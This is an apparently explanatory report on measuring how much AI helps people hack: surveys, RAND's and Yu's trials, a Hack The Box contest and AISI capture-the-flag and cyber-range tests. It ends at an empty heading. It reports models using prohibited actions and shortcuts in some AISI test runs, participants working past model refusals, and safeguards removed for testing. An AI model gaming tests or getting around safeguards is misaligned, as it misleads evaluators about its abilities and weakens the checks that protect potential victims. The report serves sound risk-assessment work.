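Nobody has measured the slope for hackers. If it is 1, they have gained almost nothing, but if it is 0.25, they have gained more than they think. Whenever the slope is between 0 and 1 and the intercept a is positive, people overestimate small gains and underestimate large ones, so the perception gap changes sign as AI improves.

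A second group with a different true gain would determine both a and b, but only if both groups misjudge their gains in the same way, and they may not. Suppose novices and experts both report a gain of 60%, while the true gain is 100% for novices and 5% for experts. These numbers are invented, but the test by Basque and colleagues found a similar pattern of widespread agreement and very unequal gains. A correction fitted to the novices would add 40 points to every report, raising the experts' figure to 100% when their true gain is 5%. No correction based on the reports alone could distinguish the two groups, because their reports are identical.

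A new tool can also make the correction wrong. People who use a chatbot can notice when a suggestion wastes their time. Those who leave an agent running for an hour see much less of the work, so they may forget how long they waited or give themselves credit for what the agent did. The contest that Tang and colleagues studied is an extreme case. Contestants formed their opinions using a chat window, while the same models were doing far better as agents. Correcting those opinions for the usual exaggeration would have moved them even further from what the models could do.

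A correction based on an old perception gap can become wrong even when the people surveyed stay the same. Suppose the ten developers who returned for METR's second experiment still believed that AI saved them about 20% of their time. Their measured saving was now 18%, so their perception gap would be only about 2 points, even though their judgement hadn't improved. Subtracting the old gap of 39 points would give a corrected saving of −19%, which was accurate in early 2025 but 37 points too low a few months later. People may also change their answers once they hear about a bias, as METR's staff possibly did in its 2026 survey.

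Averaging hackers' survey answers cancels out most random errors but not the errors they share. For example, every hacker might overrate AI's help after a month of excited news about it.

Even a researcher with both reports and measurements for the same people would have trouble finding the slope, because nobody can observe one person's true gain directly. In the test by Basque and colleagues, the difference between a person's two results includes AI's effect, but also luck and how well each program suited that person. Such noise makes the fitted slope too flat:

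fitted slope = b × variance of true gains ÷ (variance of true gains + variance of noise)

If noise causes half of the variation in measured gains, a true slope of 0.8 will be estimated as 0.4. Correcting a report means subtracting the intercept a and dividing by the slope b, so using 0.4 instead of 0.8 would double the estimated differences between hackers.

Surveys can still be useful for ranking. As long as b is positive and roughly the same for the things being compared, a larger true gain will produce a larger average report, even if nobody knows a or b. This could explain why participants in the test by Basque and colleagues were right about the most useful and most harmful features but unreliable about the others. A survey is therefore more reliable when it asks hackers which steps of an attack AI helps with most than when it asks how much AI helps. Comparisons between novices and experts,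 or between this year and last year, are riskier because a and b may differ.

### Measuring both in one experiment

Yu and colleagues could have measured the perception gap directly by adding one question to their experiment. At the end of the eight hours, before anyone had marked the reports, the researchers could have asked each person with AI how many findings they would have made without it. The group without AI averaged 5.6 confirmed findings, which is a good estimate of the right answer because people were randomly assigned to the groups.

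If participants had guessed that they would have made 9 findings on average without AI, their estimate of the gain from AI would have been 6.3 findings. The measured gain was 9.7, so they would have underestimated AI's help. An average guess of 3 would have put the gain at 12.3, which is an overestimate. The researchers would have to explain what counts as a finding, since people's own counts include claims that experts later reject. They could also ask the group without AI how many findings it would have made with AI, which would show whether using AI for a day makes people's estimates better or worse.

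Repeating this with novices and experts, and with at least two AI tools, would show whether one straight line fits all the groups. Two groups aren't enough, because a straight line always fits two points. The average score without AI also has to be fairly precise, which is difficult with 20 people whose scores vary as much as these did, so a larger trial such as RAND's would be a better place to ask for estimates. Any correction applied to surveys of hackers is a guess until someone asks hackers for an estimate and measures the same outcome.

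## Controlled trials of AI help in attack tasks

In a randomised controlled trial, a similar group of people works without AI, so nobody has to guess how they would have done without it. RAND ran such a trial on hacking for the British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The main result was that AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people could complete a whole attack, but this is much weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds.

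### What RAND did and found

From September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues tested 157 participants, split equally between people with AI tools and people without. The tools were leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, not as agents that attack the target themselves. They had eight hours to work on three attack chains, made up of challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Some participants were novices, and the rest were "technical" users, a few of whom knew something about cybersecurity.

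On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with access to AI, and the share of technical participants who finished was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. None of these differences in completion or speed was statistically significant.

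Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them at some point, and 40% of those people needed three or more further messages to make progress. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped while their safeguards were on. A developer needs to know this before releasing a model with the same safeguards, but it is a weaker guide to how much AI would help a criminal who has found a way around them.

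### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no uplift"

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if, when AI has no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A real effect is more likely to pass this test if it is larger or if the trial has more participants. Dividing RAND's 157 participants by access to AI and then into two skill tiers would leave only about 40 in each group if the tiers were equally large.

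Suppose a trial has 40 novices without AI, of whom 30% succeed, and 40 with AI, of whom 48% succeed. These numbers are invented, but the difference is the same 18 points that RAND found. The uncertainty in the difference comes from the uncertainty in both success rates:

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

95% interval = 18 ± 1.96 × 10.7 ≈ −3 to +39 points

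The interval is the range of true effects that fit the results reasonably well. It includes zero, so the researchers would have to report that the uplift wasn't significant. But it also includes 36 points, which is as far from the estimate of 18 as zero is, so the results fit an uplift of 36 points about as well as they fit no uplift. A non-significant result therefore wouldn't show that AI had no effect.

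The trial also had too few people to reliably detect a real benefit from AI. If AI raised the success rate from 30% to 48%, a trial with 40 people per group would have less than a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This chance is called statistical power. Reaching the usual target of 80% power would take about 115 people per group. Detecting a gain from 30% to 35% with the same power would take nearly 1,400 per group.

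Small trials also overestimate the gains they detect. With 40 people per group, the measured difference must be at least about 21 points to be significant. So if the true gain is 18 points, every trial that finds a significant gain will have overestimated it.

RAND's 18-point gain is still not a reliable figure. It is the highest of six noisy estimates, one for each combination of three chains and two skill tiers, so it is probably too high. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker. If technical participants went from 60% to 65% in groups of 40, novices would have gained 13 points more, with a confidence interval from about −17 to +43 points. RAND itself describes this as limited evidence.

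To show that uplift is small, a trial needs a confidence interval that lies entirely below the level that would worry a developer or government. For example, if exactly 30% succeeded in both groups, the trial would need about 160 people per group to rule out a gain of 10 percentage points.

### When almost everyone fails

The harder chains produced a floor effect, meaning they were so difficult that nearly everyone got the lowest possible result. A test that hard can't distinguish a useless tool from one that helps a lot but not enough to improve the result.

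Attack chains are especially prone to this because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a chain had six independent steps and a novice had a 40% chance of completing each one, only 0.4% of novices would complete all six. If AI raised the chance to 55% on every step, 2.8% would finish, almost seven times as many. But in a trial with 40 people per group, the expected number of finishers would be 0.2 without AI and 1.1 with it. Most likely, either nobody in the trial would finish or only one person would.

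The low completion rate can still be accurate despite a floor effect, and it is useful to know if 2025 chatbots couldn't get novices through a difficult attack in eight hours. But the rate doesn't show how close the novices came, so it can't be used to estimate how much better a model would have to be before many of them succeeded. Researchers can solve this by recording progress at each step as well as at the end. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the specialists interviewed recommended this for complex tasks. RAND also recommends concentrating on bottlenecks, the steps where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

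### Speed among those who finished

The figure of 2.2 times as fast compares novices who finished with AI to novices who finished without it. Random assignment made the two full groups alike, but the finishers in each group may differ because AI can affect who finishes.

In the invented trial, with an eight-hour limit, about 12 of the 40 novices without AI finish, taking four hours on average. With AI, 12 similar novices finish in two hours each, and another 7, who would have failed without it, finish in seven hours each.

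| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 12 | 19 |
| Average time among finishers | 4.0 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Average over all 40, counting 8 hours for those who don't finish | 6.8 hours | 6.0 hours |

AI made the stronger novices twice as fast and helped seven weaker ones finish, yet the average time among finishers hardly changed. The bias can also make AI look more helpful than it is. If refusals and false leads made all the slower people in the AI group give up, only the quick ones would be left, and the group's average time would fall even though AI had made nobody faster.

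More novices finished RAND's easiest chain with AI than without, which makes the first kind of bias more likely there. If that bias is present, the 2.2 figure is too low for people who would have finished without AI. But the figure is based on few finishers, so chance could easily have shifted it more than either bias. The last row of the table avoids both biases because it includes everyone, whether or not they finished.

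### Help in starting and help in executing

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each of RAND's attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, where AI would have helped throughout the attack. They think AI gave the novices some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both.

If that is right, the main danger from 2025 chatbots was probably an increase in the number of attackers, because people who would have given up in the first hour stayed long enough to learn. In line with this reading, RAND advises AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

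Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, describe something similar. An undergraduate with no hacking experience spent almost a year on hacking challenges with an AI agent framework, and wrote that its overview, structure and guidance made it easier to begin. But the student co-wrote the paper, had about six years of work experience with computer systems, and wasn't compared with anyone working without AI, so her account illustrates onboarding uplift but can't confirm it.

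Even a randomised trial can't easily separate the two kinds of uplift, because AI can change who gets past the first step. Suppose 16 of the 40 novices without AI get past it and 12 of them finish (75%), while 26 get past it with AI and 19 of them finish (73%). AI could have helped with execution too, despite the similar rates, because the 26 probably include ten weaker people who would have been stuck at the first step without it. If only two of those ten could have managed the rest alone, and seven did so with AI, then it helped a great deal with execution.

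A cleaner test would start all participants at the second step, with a working way into the system, and randomly assign some of them AI for the remaining steps. Any difference between the groups would then have to come from AI's help with execution.

### A biology trial with several answers

The choice of endpoint, the outcome that researchers count, can determine whether a trial appears to show uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 laboratory trial that is a good example because it measured many endpoints. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks related to making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

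| Endpoint | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Group further ahead at 22 recorded steps | 21 steps | 1 step |

The first row was the main endpoint, and the group without AI did slightly better on it. Only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, so this is another floor effect. The difference in growing cells just missed significance, even on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and so reaches significance more easily. The difference was significant among people with good attendance, but having AI could have affected attendance, so this result has the same weakness as a comparison of finishers.

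The last row is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because its 22 results aren't independent. The same people appear in each step, and anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so one group could lead in most rows because of an early advantage. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate suggests a modest benefit, and the range rules out an enormous one.

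Measuring a different outcome gives a much larger figure. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus. Chatbots are good at writing plans, but carrying one out also requires the right materials and manual skill. Researchers running a hacking trial would face a similar choice between asking participants to describe an attack and asking them to perform one.

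Between the second and last weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it had. A survey of the group without AI would have produced a higher estimate of uplift than a survey of the group that used it.

Hong and colleagues saw signs that the models contributed to the lack of uplift, since they often suggested the wrong materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and confirmed that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Newer models were more accurate. So the lack of uplift in the main endpoint was partly due to the limits of mid-2025 models, and not only to the difficulty of learning laboratory work from text.

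### A contest where teams chose their side

Hacking contests can involve far more people than trials. Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises, held a capture-the-flag contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025 with separate categories for human-only teams and teams with AI agents. Over 72 hours, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 73.3% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. (The report also gives the number of successful AI teams as 87, which would be 72.5%.)

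A gap of 26 or 27 points is larger than anything RAND found, and with over a thousand teams it can't be due to chance. But teams chose their own category, so the gap isn't an estimate of AI's effect. Connecting an AI model to hacking tools takes some skill, and a team that has done it is probably more serious about the contest than one that signed up out of curiosity.

Suppose that AI made no difference, and that 80% of serious teams and 35% of casual teams solved at least one challenge. If five in six AI teams were serious but only one in four human-only teams were, the success rates would be 72.5% and about 46%, almost exactly the published result. The AI and human-only teams would have to differ a lot in seriousness for selection to explain the whole gap, so AI probably did help, but we can't tell from the contest by how much. The true effect could also be larger than the gap if some human-only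 teams used chatbots without reporting it.

The Help Net Security article *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* described NeuroGrid as possibly "the largest controlled dataset" of its kind. It was controlled in that everyone had the same challenges and deadline, but there was no random assignment. Hack The Box could have come closer to random assignment by offering free AI access to a random half of the registered teams, then comparing all the teams that got the offer with all the teams that didn't.

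Some of the contest's other figures depend on how Hack The Box calculated them, including its headline claim that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as human-only teams. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged the ratios. When few teams solve a challenge, a small difference in solve rates can produce a large ratio. For example, if 50% of AI teams and 40% of human-only teams solve an easy challenge, and 2% and 0.2% solve a hard one, the ratios are 1.25 and 10. Their average is 5.6, but the AI teams have only 1.3 times as many solves per team across the two challenges.

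Hack The Box also reports solve rates of 27% and 16% for teams that completed at least one challenge, a ratio of about 1.7. This comparison has the same flaw as RAND's speed figures because it excludes teams that solved nothing, including more than half of the human-only teams. Including them gives rates of roughly 20% and 7%, a ratio of about 2.7.

The advantage of AI teams fell from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%. Hack The Box concludes that AI makes elite hackers faster but not much more capable. The smaller gap is weak evidence for this, because the top 5% were selected by how many challenges they solved. Selecting teams by their results shrinks almost any gap in those results, whatever AI does for experts. The conclusion may still be true, since the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

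Reports disagree even about speed. Hack The Box says that among all teams that solved a challenge, AI teams were 1.4 times as fast as human-only teams, while Help Net Security says AI teams were slightly slower on average. Both say the top AI teams were several times faster than the top human-only teams.

Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports on the company's other contests, in which two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The company warns that the number and mix of challenges changed over those years, so better AI may not be the only reason for the increase.

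### People who won't work without AI

Random assignment requires participants who accept that they may have to work without AI, and METR has found them increasingly hard to recruit. When it recruited developers for its late-2025 experiment, which covered more than 800 tasks, a growing share said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid $50 an hour and let them choose the tasks. One replied, "I really like using AI!", although they had taken part in the first experiment and wanted to help with this one.

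People who expect the most from AI are the most likely to stay out of the trial, so the developers who remain probably benefit less than average. This and the tasks that developers held back probably made METR's estimates of the speedup too low. METR can't be sure how much of the reluctance to take part was about AI, though, because it also paid less than the $150 an hour of its first experiment.

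Developers were also less likely to finish a task if they were assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the tasks they abandoned were the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. The finished work varied in code quality and in how much documentation and testing it included, so a shorter time didn't always mean the same work was done faster.

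RAND's design avoids part of this problem. RAND set the tasks, so participants couldn't hold any back, and each person had AI throughout or not at all. METR lists both changes among its options for future experiments, along with shorter sessions and higher pay. But a trial that assigns AI by person instead of by task needs more participants to detect the same effect, because ordinary differences in skill between people add noise. METR's design can reduce that noise by comparing a developer's results with AI to the same developer's results without it. Assigning AI by person also gives someone who hates working without it more reason to refuse the study, which might forbid AI for the whole day.

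A trial of professional penetration testers would probably now have this problem, since almost everyone Yu and colleagues surveyed already used language models for that work. Novices are easier to study because they have no working habits to give up.

### What a trial can't recreate

A volunteer in a hacking trial who is stuck after six hours loses little by stopping, while a criminal can come back the next day or try a different company. The novices in RAND's trial had eight hours, so we can't tell from its result how many would have completed the harder chains in a month. More time could increase the uplift from AI if people learn to use AI better, or reduce the uplift if those without AI catch up.

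Even an unrealistic practice network can show whether AI helps someone exploit a known weakness, as long as nobody treats the result as the success rate of real attacks. A specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed went a little too far in asking, "If it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" The specialist was working on a cybersecurity study and worried about whether its practice environment resembled the real world.

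Keeping AI away from the control group is also difficult, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If a tenth of the control group secretly used AI and gained as much from it as the AI group, a true uplift of 18 points would be measured as about 16. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the laptops and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI for help with the study.

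Participants can't be blinded, since they know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Those who get AI may try harder because they expect to do well, and those who don't may be discouraged. Both effects would raise the measured uplift. A government may want to count them, because real attackers also know when they have AI, and confidence may be part of what makes a beginner attempt an attack. They are an error only if the result is used to measure the model's technical ability.

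The AI can change during a trial. The specialist on the cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had started to refuse more requests while the team was planning its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens during a trial, early and late participants use different versions, and their average result doesn't measure the effect of either one. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

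A trial's results go out of date as new models come out. The newest models in RAND's trial were from August 2025, and RAND published the results in May 2026. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute had built. Repeating a trial on a new model is harder than rerunning an automated test because researchers have to recruit new people.

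Findings of little uplift go out of date more easily than findings of large uplift. If a trial finds large uplift from an old model, a newer one will probably help at least as much, unless its safeguards are much stricter. But a finding of little uplift, such as RAND's, is almost no evidence of how much the next model will help.

### Why a later trial found much larger gains

In the trial by Yu and colleagues, AI raised the share of people who reached the practice network's internal systems by 50 percentage points, far more than the 18 points in RAND's trial. Chance could account for some of the difference, because the plausible range for Yu's result starts at about 20 points, and RAND's would reach 39 if it was as wide as the range in the invented example. The trials also differed in almost everything except the time limit.

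| | RAND | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Chatbots from 2025 | A coding agent in 2026 |
| Refusals | Half of those with AI met them | Researchers chose a model that seldom refused |
| Participants | Novices and technical users | People matched by penetration testing experience |
| Task | Complete set attack chains | Find as much as possible in one network |
| Credit for partial success | Little, if completion is what counts | Points for every confirmed finding |
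| Time limit | Eight hours | Eight hours |

The difference in skill doesn't explain much by itself. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, so a trial with more experienced people should have found a smaller gain. But the effect of skill may depend on how hard the task is. AI can help someone a lot with a task far beyond their ability and still not enable them to finish it, while a person who can nearly finish alone may need only one good suggestion. Experienced people could therefore show more uplift than novices on a hard task, even if novices show more on an easy one.

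Yu's task also left more room for a difference to appear. All 40 participants broke into at least one system on the outer edge of the network, so nobody had the lowest possible score, and every further finding added to their score. RAND's participants could make considerable progress on a hard chain and still count as failures. This can explain why Yu's two groups scored so differently. It is a weaker explanation for the 50-point difference in reaching an internal system, because that was also a yes-or-no outcome and most people without AI failed to achieve it.

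The agent probably matters most. A novice with a chatbot has to run each command and describe any problem well enough to get a useful answer, while an agent does this itself. All 20 people with AI in Yu's trial began by handing it the whole task, then stepped in about seven times an hour on average, most often to tell it what to try next. They no longer had to type and copy commands, but they still had to direct the agent, and experience helps with that.

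Results on RAND's own challenges support this explanation. Sperisen and colleagues found that by April 2026, Claude Code could solve every one of them in under an hour. But Claude Code was running newer models than the participants had used as chatbots, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from letting them act on their own.

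## Capture-the-flag tests of AI working alone

RAND repeated its hacking challenges in 2026 with an AI agent instead of human participants. The agent attacked the same targets that people had attacked in the earlier trial, and the test was whether it found the flags. These tests cost far less than trials, and researchers can rerun them whenever a new model comes out. They measure a model's ability rather than its uplift, but the two become similar once a model can complete a whole attack by itself.

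### How researchers build and score a test

Researchers give an agent a prepared target, an instruction, some standard tools and a computing budget. The agent runs commands and reads the results until it submits the flag or uses up the budget. A program checks the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 99% on practitioner-level tasks and 71.4% on expert-level tasks.

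The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a score is usually a success rate over many attempts. Two other figures follow from it:

average cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − success rate)ⁿ

If an agent solves a task in 20% of attempts and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $25 on average, and ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. A low success rate can therefore be enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one who has only one chance.

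The flag itself makes the job easier. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that models solved 9 of 10 challenges. It also says that a clear definition of success keeps agents working when they might otherwise stop after a few discoveries. Intruders in a real company's network have no secret text to find that would confirm they are done.

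When a test pairs a person with a model, the result also depends on how well the person uses the model, as the contest studied by Tang and colleagues showed. Testing the model alone avoids this problem but leaves no control group. The test estimates only what happens with AI, so the figure for what happens without it has to come from another source.

### RAND's retest

Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the commercially available models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20 in fees. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. In the human trial, almost nobody had finished the harder attack chains.

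The AI tools used in the human trial are now out of date, and so are its figures for people with AI. But its figures for people without AI are still useful as a baseline for comparison, because a new model doesn't change how well a novice does alone.

Let s be the agent's success rate, p the novice's success rate without AI, and r the chance that the novice manages to get the agent and run it. A novice who can't run it is left with p. With the agent on offer, the novice's overall chance of success is r × s + (1 − r) × p. Subtracting p gives:

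uplift = r × (s − p)

If every novice can run the agent, r is 1 and the uplift is the agent's success rate minus the novice's. Suppose instead that half of all novices can get the agent running, and that it succeeds 90% of the time. The uplift is then 30 percentage points on a task that 30% of novices can do alone, and 45 points on a task that none can. RAND's harder chains were close to the second case, so they should show the largest uplift with agents, although they showed almost none in the human trial.

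The formula assumes that the person neither helps nor hinders the agent. That is wrong for experienced people. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, they got further into the network with an AI than the same AI did alone. A novice would probably help less, and could even hinder the agent by stopping it too early.

Nobody has measured r. Sperisen and colleagues write that people without any cyber expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code, and that chatbots can help them install it. This is a plausible inference, but no novices took part in the retest, and the researchers who ran it could presumably recognize a hung process. An easy way to check would be to give 40 novices a subscription and an afternoon to try the challenges.

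The retest also has a small flaw. One model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money and made the run easier than a fresh one would have been. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

On the harder chains, these agents provide very large uplift over a search engine, and even over a chatbot from 2025. But they already solve all of RAND's challenges, so those challenges can no longer show whether a newer model adds any danger.

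### Estimating novice uplift from a model's code

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tries to measure how much AI helps novices with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Its eight tasks are ones that a "script kiddie", an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's programs, might realistically attempt. After experts checked that the steps of each task were feasible, the researchers asked ten models from mid-2025 for code, step by step. The models rarely refused, even though they identified safety concerns when asked about them separately. Most produced functionally complete code.

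Testing AI alone needs no human participants, but it can't measure uplift, because a novice may not know where to run a working program or what to do when it stops. The researchers therefore ran a study with 38 novices, who made 101 attempts. Those who got code from AI progressed 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71.

A second analysis of the same study was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that an attempt with AI code would go further than one without, where 50% would mean no difference. The estimate is imprecise because the analysis combined results task by task, and there were only eight tasks.

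Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile on average closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain could be luck, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, regardless of help.

One extra step is a small gain compared with what RAND found less than a year later with agents, which run and fix the code themselves. The benchmark's approach is now most useful for tasks that agents can't yet finish alone.

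### Results in late 2026

Models improved quickly. Claude solved nothing in two of the hardest contests of spring 2025, according to Anthropic. In an easier contest that June, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Its previous estimate was a doubling every 8 months, or less than threefold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the tasks were becoming too easy by that point.

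Short tasks also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult, so AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a whole attack chain. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step range, The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company.

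AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its last run ended by an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

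Thesis9 also mentions an error in the setup that gave the model a head start, so a correct version of the range would be somewhat harder. Twelve successes out of twelve also don't prove perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get that result about one time in twenty. Neither problem is large enough to explain a jump from no successes to success on every attempt.

GPT-6 Astra looks much less impressive in some other tests of the same two models. The table shows the results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* alongside AISI's.

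| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Zero Energy | No successes | Success in all 11 completed runs |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Someone who saw only the second row would conclude that the models were almost equally capable. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs when a model scores so close to the maximum that the test can't show how much better the next one is. It is the opposite of the floor effect in RAND's human trial. Epoch AI, a research group, found that saturated tests had also misled people who compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, because many of the early tests couldn't show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

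Saturation can't explain the last row, because both models failed about half the time. The ability to evade detection apparently didn't improve along with the rest. Anthropic reported similarly uneven results in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document describing the model's tests and safeguards). Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A single score for "cyber capability" can hide such differences, which matter because an attack chain often depends on the weakest ability.

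### Why the tests may overstate the danger

Most targets in these tests have a weakness by design, often a known one, so a persistent agent will eventually find something. A real company may have no weakness that the agent can use. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Having no usable weakness matters most when an attacker wants one particular victim, since a thief who will take any victim can look for companies that haven't installed their updates. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

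AISI noted in July 2026 that its ranges have also lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. Nobody was defending Zero Energy either. Defenders could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent always completes a 32-step attack when nobody is watching. If each step has an independent 3% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, the agent finishes 38% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it finishes 3% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance at an ordinary company, and many small companies have no security team.

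Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders, but they warn that such tests are expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. One option is a contest in which every team attacks and defends at once. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used this format with AI agents on both sides, and defenders had to keep their services both secure and running. This format also measures some of the help AI gives defenders, which an ordinary capture-the-flag test leaves out.

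Training contamination is another reason to doubt these scores. The internet text a model learns from may include the solution to a published challenge, in which case the test partly measures memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer vulnerabilities may have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole 61-point gap. Contamination inflates estimates of a model's ability to find new flaws more than estimates of its ability to exploit known ones, because a memorised solution still works against a real system that has the old flaw.

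Models also sometimes cheat on these tests. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, every model used prohibited actions or shortcuts around the intended solution, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. If all those runs counted as successes, a model's true success rate could be up to 14 percentage points lower than its score. A real attacker could also use an unexpected way in, but some shortcuts exist only in tests.

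Finally, AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, which can make a large difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable 5's safeguards detect hacking, they hand the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although a determined attacker can try more than once.

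Tests without safeguards are a better guide to what attackers will have a few months later. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and in July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) fits that estimate. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new ranges the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. RAND's retest doesn't depend on this argument, because it used models already on public sale.

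### Why they may understate it

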